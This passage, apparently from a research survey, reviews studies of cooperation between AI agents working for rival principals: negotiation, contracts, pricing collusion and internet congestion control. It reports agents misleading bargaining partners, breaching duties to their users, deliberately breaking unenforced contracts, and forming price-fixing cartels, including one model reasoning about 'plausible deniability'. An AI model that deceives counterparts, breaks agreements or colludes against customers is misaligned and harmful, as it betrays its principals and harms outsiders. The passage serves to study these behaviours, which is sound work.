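Written rules worked less well for group orders. The experimenters told agents not to override each other's choices or place the order too early. Claude teams improved but still did much worse than the coordinator, and agents kept overriding each other. A technical barrier worked better. When the experimenters reran failed team episodes, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 46% of them with no change, and in 73% when the platform blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. For Sonnet 5, the figures were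 30% and 62%. Letting only a designated leader place the order made almost no difference.

All of these rules are imposed, and they rely on an authority that every user accepts, such as an employer, a clinic or a platform. Rival companies could share a platform that makes agents read their messages, because the requirement treats everyone alike. They would find it harder to accept a leader who decides whose work is worth more, and each would have reason to exaggerate the importance of its own jobs.

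The experiments also gave the agents few of the conditions that support restraint in Ostrom's villages or Shasta County. Each encounter was short, and the agents built no reputation from it. The agents in each conflict ran on the same model, and their users were mostly colleagues, patients of one clinic or people sharing a meal. Longer experiments would be expensive, since running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens. A cheaper next step would be to repeat the migration experiment with models from different companies, tell each agent that it works for a competitor of the others, and let the same agents meet again the next day with a record of who kept the last truce.

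## Negotiation and contracts between language-model agents

In the migration experiment, agents usually agreed on a truce only after they had done some damage. Agents that can exchange messages might agree on limits before any damage is done, even if they share no convention. The two assistants on the booking service could split the sixty requests between them, or one could pay the other to poll less. Each would have to recognise terms that benefit its own traveller, judge whether the other's claims are true, and keep the agreement. Most studies of LLM negotiation have tested the first two abilities by having agents bargain over prices.

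### Skill and honesty in bargaining

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's highest price was always above the seller's lowest, so a deal could benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's reached the seller's. In some trials, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only a range for its opponent's limit. Each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, played against itself.

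Nearly all trials ended in a deal, but the informed agents were often misleading. A language model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed that the lowest price it could accept was about $1 higher than it really was. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. A second judge ranked the experiments in almost the same order but gave different scores.

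Misleading the other side did not help. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers still captured about 70% of the gains from trade. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the opponent's real limit in about two thirds of trials, and the informed agents conceded instead of exploiting what they knew. Not knowing the opponent's limit therefore helped an agent somewhat as commitments do in Schelling's account of bargaining. This result might not hold in negotiations between different models.

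Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. As a seller, it moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the available gains, depending on the training method. Its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72, although nothing in the training had rewarded deception. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. A company that trains agents on earnings could therefore produce agents that exaggerate how much they lose by holding back. In the polling example, an agent that gives up 2 by holding back could claim to give up 2.9, and a victim that would otherwise lose 3 would still be slightly better off paying that amount.

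Agents also accept terms that leave their principals worse off. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a product's quantity and price in which only the buyer knew the demand. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest.

Even strong models make such mistakes when a contract's value depends on uncertain events. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts that ran for several weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts were worse for at least one side than no deal. Unless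 prompted, the agents never included a clause covering short deliveries. A deal to limit polling would need similar clauses, for example to cover a day when the service can answer only half its usual requests.

An agent can also get a good price by means its principal would not accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models in simulated disputes and sales in which each agent had a user, a limit and sometimes confidential facts to protect. In 48% of the agreements, the agent breached at least one duty to its user, for instance by revealing the limit or accepting terms without the required approval. When a rule-based agent added one sentence stating its user's limit, its share of the achievable gains fell from 70% to zero. Liu's scripted opponent exploited every such disclosure. Today's language models often fail to do so, but a rival company could program its agent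 to do the same.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Unlike a sale, which can be completed at once, an agreement to show restraint has to be kept over time. Sajja and colleagues tested separately whether agents keep their agreements by giving the same three models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out. The other party was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the agent did. An agent that broke the contract lost only the remaining trade.

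GPT-5.6 Sol agents acting as customers broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Among suppliers, Claude Opus 5 agents did so in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol agents in 29% and Gemini agents in 16%. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate.

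The agents had instructions to maximise their own gains, and a customer that never expects to meet the supplier again gains by keeping the last payment. Sajja and colleagues found that agents broke far fewer contracts (between 2.8% and 13.1%) when the prompt forbade them to defect first or mentioned future dealings, but they earned less. A company therefore has a reason to leave such wording out of its agent's prompt, and its trading partners cannot easily check whether it did.

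### Reputation, mediators and binding payments

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile. It tested six models in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it also takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

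When the agents played only once and had no further support, all the newer models defected almost every time, including those that did not reason at length. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see a record of each new partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
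- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. Its rules are public, and it can act differently depending on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a version and the group chose one by approval voting. A contract took effect only if every agent then accepted it.

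The polling game shows how mediation and contracts work. A mediator could promise to hold back for both agents if both delegate, and to poll aggressively for the one that delegates if the other does not. Delegating is then never worse than acting alone, and if both delegate, each gets 0 instead of the −1 that each gets when both poll aggressively. Alternatively, a contract could make holding back the better choice whatever the other agent does, by requiring any agent that polls aggressively to pay the other 2.5. If the other agent holds back, polling aggressively yields 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from holding back. If the other agent polls aggressively, holding back yields −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, which is better than the −1 from polling aggressively too.

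In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games. The second column shows what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues calculated this column from the recorded games, but could not do so for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
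| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In practice, the models differed. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) reached 85–87%, while GPT-4o reached only 24% because it often failed to delegate. Under contracts, both Gemini versions earned more than 100% because other agents paid them. Claude averaged 56% and was sometimes too generous to agents that defected. Under repetition, every model reached between 50% and 65%.

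The poor results for reputation matter most for agents on the web, which rarely meet the same partner twice. The tested agents punished defectors, but they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. A longer record made cooperation less common, perhaps because the models handled the extra information badly. Kandori's labels and Friedman and Resnick's identifiers might not help such agents much unless developers also teach them to use the information.

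The second column contrasts with the simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which cooperation mostly disappeared from large groups as users copied the assistants that earned more. Such copying helps cooperation when a mechanism makes restraint profitable. But Tewolde and colleagues' games had only two or three players, and their simulation carried out every contract and every mediator's decision without charge or error.

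### Contracts on a coloured board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements that take several turns to carry out. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the opposite corner earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one that doesn't earns nothing.

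The players can promise to pay for each other's moves. For example, Red may offer to pay for Blue's next step onto a red square if Blue will pay for Red's next step onto a blue one. These promises are not binding, so a player that has received help can refuse to return it. Across six models, each playing against itself, players broke 32% of the promises when they came due, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

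Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- In a *coded tile contract*, the players agree on which squares each will pay for. A language model turns the agreement into structured data that the game can execute, and both players must approve it. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that cannot pay immediately scores zero.
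- A *worded tile contract* covers the same kind of promise but remains a conversation. Before every move, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- In a *points contract*, a player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches its goal. The game moves the points at the end.

Players could still make ordinary promises alongside the contract, and the last column shows how many they broke. On asymmetric boards, Red can reach its goal alone but Blue needs help.

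| Form of contract | Both reach the goal, all boards | Both do better than alone, asymmetric boards | Ordinary promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Coded tiles | 79% | 6% | 29% |
| Worded tiles | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| Points | 62% | 10% | 30% |

The coded contract helped most. It replaced some promises with transfers that neither player could refuse, but made little difference to how often players broke their other promises. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished 46% of the time with the worded contract, compared with 61% with no contract. Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player on these boards, so players still had to help each other outside the contract. Players with a worded contract offered this help less often, apparently because they thought the contract was enough.

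Asymmetric boards were hardest because an even exchange doesn't improve Red's score. Red can finish alone with 10 chips left and score 70. If each player spends a chip on one of the other's moves, Red still finishes with 10. If Blue instead spends chips on two of Red's moves in return for one, Red finishes with 11 chips and scores 75, and Blue scores 65 instead of nothing. To find this deal, Red has to plan a different route across blue squares and ask for more than it gives.

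The models usually missed such deals. On asymmetric boards, 49% of the coded tile contracts gave both players the same number of squares. These contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. A points contract lets Blue give Red points for its help, but it doesn't oblige Red to cover any particular square. The delay also mattered. When players could swap chips immediately, both did better than they would have alone on 20% of asymmetric boards, even without a contract.

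Blue is in a similar position to the standard traveller, who must give the priority traveller a reason to hold back. Blue benefited partly because the models playing Red accepted terms even when they gained nothing from them, which a company might not want its agent to do. The models were not the strongest available, and most played each board only once under each form of contract.

### Who would enforce a contract between rivals

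In both *CoopEval* and the board game, the experimenters' software enforced the contracts. It saw every action, held the points or chips, and could transfer them without either player's consent. Competing companies would need someone else to enforce their contracts.

A shared platform comes closest to enforcing such a contract. If one assistant sells the other the exclusive right to send requests in even-numbered seconds, the booking service can refuse the seller's requests in those seconds. The seller then cannot break the agreement from the same account, though its principal might open another. The platform's operator must be willing to run the scheme, and both companies must trust it with the terms of their contract.

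Where no platform controls the harmful act, the companies could leave deposits with a third party that pays out after a breach. The third party would again have to determine who caused the harm, and it would also have to interpret the contract. In the board game, the language model that interpreted worded contracts made 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, but it only had to match moves to squares. A promise to "poll considerately" is much more ambiguous, and a company could train its agent to exploit that.

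Courts could hold the companies to a contract if their agents had authority to sign it. But a lawsuit over a few seconds' delay would cost far more than the harm. Ellickson's ranchers avoided the law for a similar reason and relied on each other's goodwill. Lost future business may be a more practical penalty if the companies expect to keep dealing with each other, as Sajja and colleagues' prompts about repeated dealings suggest.

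### Does software make bargaining nearly free?

Coase's argument about payments for restraint depends on low transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically, because agents can search, communicate and draw up contracts at little cost. Agents may also reduce the cost of verifying identities and enforcing contracts. But the paper also predicts new problems, such as congestion, and treats the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

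The experiments support the part about communication. Agents reached agreement in about 98% of Sajja and colleagues' negotiations and 99% of Liang and Xu's. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees, who had no say once bargaining began. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Restraint in the polling example yields a joint gain of only 1 per meeting, so a deal there could be worthwhile only if bargaining takes as little effort as it did here.

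Even when agents make bargaining easy, the side with the stronger model can get better terms. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. Opus agents sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. If payments for restraint worked the same way, people with weaker agents could pay more for the same restraint without noticing. Project Deal is weaker evidence about keeping promises, because the participants were colleagues who met to hand over their goods.

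The standard Coase theorem assumes that bargainers know each other's values. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this knowledge helped some models and hurt others. When two GPT-6 Sol agents traded resources, they achieved 98% of the maximum joint gains if each knew how the other ranked the resources, but 91% if each knew the resources' exact value to the other. Claude Sonnet 5 agents improved from 72% to 86% with exact values. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full information lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result from 95% to 64%. Agents that knew the others' values often demanded more, and some beneficial trades then failed.

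Software has therefore made it easy to reach an agreement, but it is still much harder to reach a good one and ensure that both sides keep it. Because messages cost almost nothing to send, agents can also more easily threaten many victims with a nuisance and demand payment. A service might need to limit how many offers its users' agents can send each other.

### Bargains over side effects and people who are absent

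Agents in these experiments bargained over prices, goods, chips and points, not over a side effect of some other task. *CoopEval*'s contracts come closest, since they attach a payment to an action that harms another player, but the players could read the size of that harm from a table. An assistant on the booking service would first have to discover that another agent was slowing its searches, estimate the loss and find somebody to pay.

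The experiments also didn't include a third party that a deal could harm. In the closest case, Liu's, an agent's own user can be worse off because of what the agent reveals or accepts in a conversation the user doesn't see. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could also support collusion. For example, two assistants could agree to use thirty requests a minute each, which would end their conflict but leave nothing for a third traveller. A binding contract would make this arrangement more stable.

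An experimenter could address both gaps at once by giving two agents unrelated tasks on a busy service, letting them sign contracts, and measuring how long a third user waits. In one version, the third user's agent could join the negotiation. In another, the first two agents would know about the third user but have no way to contact it. Comparing the waiting times would show whether agents avoid delaying people who have nothing to offer in return.

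## Pricing studies: restraint between rivals at customers' expense

When sellers stop undercutting each other, they end their own conflict, but their customers pay higher prices. Pricing is the best-documented case of restraint between agents of rival principals, because prices are easy to record, economists can calculate what prices competition would produce, and companies have used pricing software for years. It is also a warning, because a price cut harms a competitor but helps buyers. Sellers' agents that learned never to harm each other would form a cartel, a group of sellers that keeps prices high by not competing.

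A market that economists often use in these studies shows how much is at stake. Two sellers offer similar products, and each unit costs its seller 1 to supply. Out of 100 potential customers, seller A gets

100 × e^(4(2 − p_A)) / (e^(4(2 − p_A)) + e^(4(2 − p_B)) + 1)

where p_A and p_B are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The table gives the results that follow from this formula. Buyers' benefit is how much better off they are than if neither product existed.

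| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92, as a monopolist would | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 45.7 |
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |

Seller A gains about 7 by cutting its price while B stays at 1.92. If B responds by charging the competitive price forever, A loses about 11 in every later period. By the condition for repeated games, the threat of this response deters the price cut if δ is at least about 0.4, compared with 2/3 in the polling example. Sellers can therefore sustain a cartel here without much patience.

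### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put *Q-learning* programs in this market, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each program worked for one seller and could not communicate with the other. It kept a table that estimated how much each possible price would earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers had charged last time. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried a random one, and then corrected its table:

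new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

In a study by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs that learn settled on prices well above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in reply, and over the next few periods both returned to their original prices. This retaliation made the first cut unprofitable. Because the retaliation was temporary, a single deviation did not end the collusion, as permanent retaliation would have.

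Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which would take centuries at one price a day, and competitors could easily exploit them. Some high prices may also come from poor learning, since a program that has rarely tried a low price may not have learned that undercutting pays. The forced price cut helps to tell the two explanations apart, because a program that had failed to explore would not be expected to punish its competitor. However, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that telling Q-learning programs that customers buy less at higher prices could change the results substantially.

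### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise its seller's long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

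Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the first, which also brought profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily choose the first version without any thought of harming customers. When asked, agents given that version showed that they also knew a lower price would bring more sales, so the second version seems to have kept prices lower by changing what the agents paid attention to.

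The agents' notes suggest that fear of a price war contributed to the high prices. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. The price rose on average by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

The agents also followed each other's price changes, which Fish and colleagues interpret as a pattern of reward and punishment. With the first set of instructions, the punishment was mild. A price cut of 10 cents led the competitor to charge about 1 cent less in the next period, and this response faded by about half each period. If the same pattern held after a one-period cut from 1.92 to 1.66, seller A would lose only about a third of what it had gained. The agents may therefore have kept prices high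 partly because they overestimated the danger of cutting them. Some even charged more than a monopolist would, which a careful profit-maximiser would not do. A competitor willing to experiment might have broken this restraint quite easily, although agents might respond more strongly to a large cut than to a small one.

The August 2026 version of the study answers several doubts about simulated collusion. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random noise, made demand for the two products unequal, told agents to discount the future, or let the sellers use different pricing algorithms. Prices also stayed above that level with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. But the simulated market was still simple, whereas real sellers face changing costs and new competitors.

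### More sellers, with and without a way to talk

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, because each has more customers to win by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues found some support for this. Their programs captured about 85% of the possible gain from collusion with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 included markets with three to eight AI agents as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

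The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs and goods would also charge the same price under perfect competition, at or just above cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not report how far above the wholesale price the sellers matched. The agents' similarity may also have helped them match prices, since Anthropic presents the result as an example of agents acting alike. Agents from different developers might take longer to match prices without exchanging messages.

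Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between themselves. The fishers of Alanya divided up their waters in much the same way, but their arrangement kept boats from blocking each other's nets, while dividing up products takes away buyers' alternatives.

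### Cartels in a vending-machine simulation

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. Each agent runs a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year, buys stock, sets prices and can email its competitors. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the test.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel in them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined price cartels in earlier tests. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

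In one run, Fable 5's reasoning first ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Elsewhere it reasoned that the customers were only part of a simulation. Its conduct therefore may not predict how it would treat real customers. Fable 5 finished behind both competitors despite colluding.

Cartels between these agents can be unreliable. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch story about a later round in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14, which cut its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and undercut everyone who kept to the agreement. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke truces.

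Buyers benefit when sellers cheat each other in this way. This complicates the search for agents that keep their promises, because the reliability that would let two assistants share a booking service would also let two sellers keep to an agreed minimum price. Developers who train agents to honour agreements would therefore have to teach them which agreements to refuse.

Anthropic left business training and training against hostile agents out of Opus 4.8. As a result, according to Anthropic's system card, the model negotiated worse deals and was more vulnerable to scammers. The company links the omitted training to misaligned behaviour, "including dishonesty", but does not mention cartels. Anderson counts cartels among the training's effects and reports that the bad behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined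 cartels, though less often than its predecessors. The training may have made collusion more common, but a model apparently doesn't need it to recognise that a price floor would be profitable.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. German petrol stations must report price changes to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The database records every price but not whether a person or software set it. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, for example by changing prices more often or responding faster to nearby competitors, and inferred that these stations had started using the software.

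Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when local conditions were changing anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions made at brand headquarters. A station was more likely to adopt the software if many of its brand's other stations did, for reasons that had little to do with its own neighbourhood.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely helped to predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. In an early version of the study, from 2020, the increase was 9% for adopters with competitors and 28% in two-station areas where both had adopted. In that version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted,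 which suggests that the software, or the people adjusting it, had to learn how the competitor would react.

This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but it does not show how. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's did. Or they may simply have matched every cut within minutes, so that a station gained almost nothing by cutting its price because its competitor's customers had no time to switch. Matching would make drivers pay more without any program having to learn a strategy.

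### A test for harm to outsiders

To tell acceptable restraint from collusion, one can ask whom the restraint harms, compared with what would happen without it, and whether those people would agree to it if they understood it. The question has to cover people who have no part in the negotiation because, as Ellickson warned, a close-knit group's norms may serve its members at everyone else's expense.

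Suppose two assistants each send the booking service 60 requests a minute, and a third traveller's assistant sends one. The service can answer only 60 of these 121 requests, so the third traveller gets an answer about half the time. Now suppose the two heavy users adopt a queueing rule under which each sends at most 10 requests a minute and the service answers everyone in order of arrival. The service can then answer all 21 requests. Any disadvantage of the rule falls on the two travellers whose assistants adopted it, and the third traveller has good reason to agree to it. If the two assistants instead each reserve 30 of the 60 requests the service can answer each minute, they still stop harming each other, but the third traveller gets no answers and would object.

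A price floor clearly fails the test. If the two sellers in the table raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.92, they gain about 23 between them and the buyers lose about 39. The buyers would refuse, and the sellers could not pay them enough to agree, because the sellers' entire gain would not cover the buyers' loss.

Some cases are harder to judge. When fishers limit their catch, buyers may pay more for fish this year, but they might well accept that if the stock would otherwise collapse. Sellers can similarly defend a price floor by claiming that a price war would bankrupt one of them and leave buyers facing a monopoly. Fable 5's talk of "market stabilization" is a reason not to let the agents judge such claims themselves. A platform could publish the agents' rules and let affected users object. It could also suspend a rule temporarily and measure the effect on outsiders' waiting times or prices.

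### Parallel pricing and the law

Competition law applies a different test, which is whether the sellers agreed. As of 2026, a seller in the United States or the European Union may generally watch and match a competitor's prices, and parallel prices alone do not prove an offence. Authorities need evidence of an agreement or, in the EU, at least of a "concerted practice", meaning contact through which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing. If agents negotiated minimum prices over a private channel, that would be strong evidence. A company could not easily avoid liability by blaming its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

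Agents that match each other's high prices through public listings may well stay within the law, even though buyers pay as much as they would under an agreement. The economist Timo Klein noted in 2020 that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, because a company may not know what strategy its software has learned. Asking the software may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

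## Software of rival owners on networks, websites and roads

The pricing software at German petrol stations reduced competition at drivers' expense. Programs with different owners also share networks, websites and roads, where restraint more often benefits everyone. Some of these programs have been in use for decades, so there is a record of which rules lasted.

### The internet's congestion collapse

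The internet has had the same problem as the booking service for about forty years. It carries data in small pieces called packets, and software on each computer controls how fast they are sent. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they wait in a queue. Once the queue is full, the link discards any more that arrive.

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and UC Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to the software for TCP, the protocol that manages most transfers on the internet. If a sender received no confirmation of a packet in time, it treated the packet as lost and sent it again. On a congested network, the first copy was often only late. The second copy added to the congestion, which delayed more packets and triggered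 more copies.

Their remedy required no agreement between senders. A sender starts with one packet in transit and doubles the number after each round trip until packets go missing. It treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and halves the number in transit. From then on it adds one packet per round trip to keep testing for more room. In a test with four simultaneous transfers, the old software sent 11,000 packets, of which 4,000 were repeats, and wasted about a quarter of the link's capacity. With the new software, 1% of the packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link.

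Slowing down poses a social dilemma because a sender may gain little from its own restraint. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, points out that on a link with many users, a sender's delays and losses can depend little on how fast it sends. The internet has nevertheless gone many years without another such collapse, even though in theory restraint should rarely last among millions of anonymous strangers.

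Internet users didn't have to choose restraint because it came with their operating systems. A small number of programmers made the choice for them. Jacobson and Karels put the new rules into Berkeley Unix, and standards later required them in TCP. Most users don't know that their computers limit how fast they send data, and few could rewrite the software if they did. In 1999, Floyd and Fall warned in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* that the internet was no longer "a small, closely knit user community" and could not rely on every computer to follow the rules.

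A TCP sender slows down when the link is congested, whether or not other senders do, so others can exploit it. Floyd simulated three TCP transfers that shared a link with a fourth sender that never slowed down. The fourth sender's recipient could accept data at only about 9% of the link's speed. When that sender transmitted at 131.5% of the link's capacity, the three TCP transfers together got 2.4% of it. The fourth sender delivered only 8.4%, exactly what it had delivered when sending at a fifteenth of that speed, so it gained nothing by crowding out the others.

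Floyd also feared an arms race. A company could advertise a "faster TCP" that took more than its share, and its competitors would then have to match it. Some web browsers had already got around the rule by opening several connections to the same site. Each connection obeyed TCP, but a browser with four connections could get roughly four times the capacity of a program with one. The web's standard then set a limit of two connections per server. Extra connections get around a limit, just as extra accounts do on the booking service, unless the limit applies to whoever benefits from them.

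### Google's BBR

A single large company can change the mix of traffic on the internet by itself. Most servers that run Linux use a method called CUBIC, which, like its predecessors, slows down when packets go missing. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which estimates how fast a route can carry data and sends at that rate. The first version mostly ignored missing packets. Companies such as Dropbox and Spotify adopted BBR mainly because it was faster, according to Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*

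When the two methods fill a link, CUBIC backs off and BBR largely doesn't. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that a BBR transfer takes about 40% of the link, less than an equal share, when it competes with one transfer that uses an older method called Reno. But a single BBR transfer also takes about 40% against thousands of transfers that use older methods, which is far more than an equal share.

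The gain from switching to BBR shrinks as others switch too, just as the gain from insisting in Hawk-Dove shrinks when more of the others insist. Suppose ten transfers share a link, and those using BBR get 40% of it in total, however many there are. If only one uses BBR, it gets 40% and the nine using CUBIC get 6.7% each. If four use BBR, all ten get 10%. A fifth would get only 8% by switching, so it is better off staying with CUBIC. Mishra and colleagues' more realistic model, in which BBR's total share depends on conditions such as the length of the queue, also predicts a stable mixture of BBR and CUBIC if websites choose whichever is faster for them.

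Later measurements are compatible with this prediction. In *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) tested the 20,000 most popular websites in 2023. CUBIC was still the most common method, and BBR's share had shrunk since 2019. Some sites had returned to CUBIC, though the tests could not show why. By then Google had released a gentler second version of BBR, which most new adopters used. Most early adopters that still used BBR had kept the first version.

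Google itself had moved all its sites to a third version of BBR by 2025 (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*). Concern for others may have contributed, but Google also had its own reasons. BBR transfers harmed each other as well as CUBIC transfers, and the first version caused many packets to be resent. Google is also seeking approval for BBR from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards and requires BBR to coexist better with CUBIC before approving it.

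### Judging newcomers by the harm they do

Engineers used to judge a new congestion-control method mainly by whether it split a link equally with existing ones. In 2019, Ware and colleagues argued that this was the wrong test for deciding whether to release a method. CUBIC connections don't always split a link equally even with each other. A common fairness score is also the same whether a new method takes 90% of a link or 10%, although existing users have reason to complain only in the first case.

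They proposed measuring how much existing users lose:

harm = (performance alone − performance with the newcomer) / performance alone

For example, if Alice's video call drops from 15 to 10 megabits per second when her roommate starts a large file transfer, the harm is 5/15, or 0.33. For delays, where less is better, the formula divides the increase by the new value, so a rise from 40 to 50 milliseconds is a harm of 0.2.

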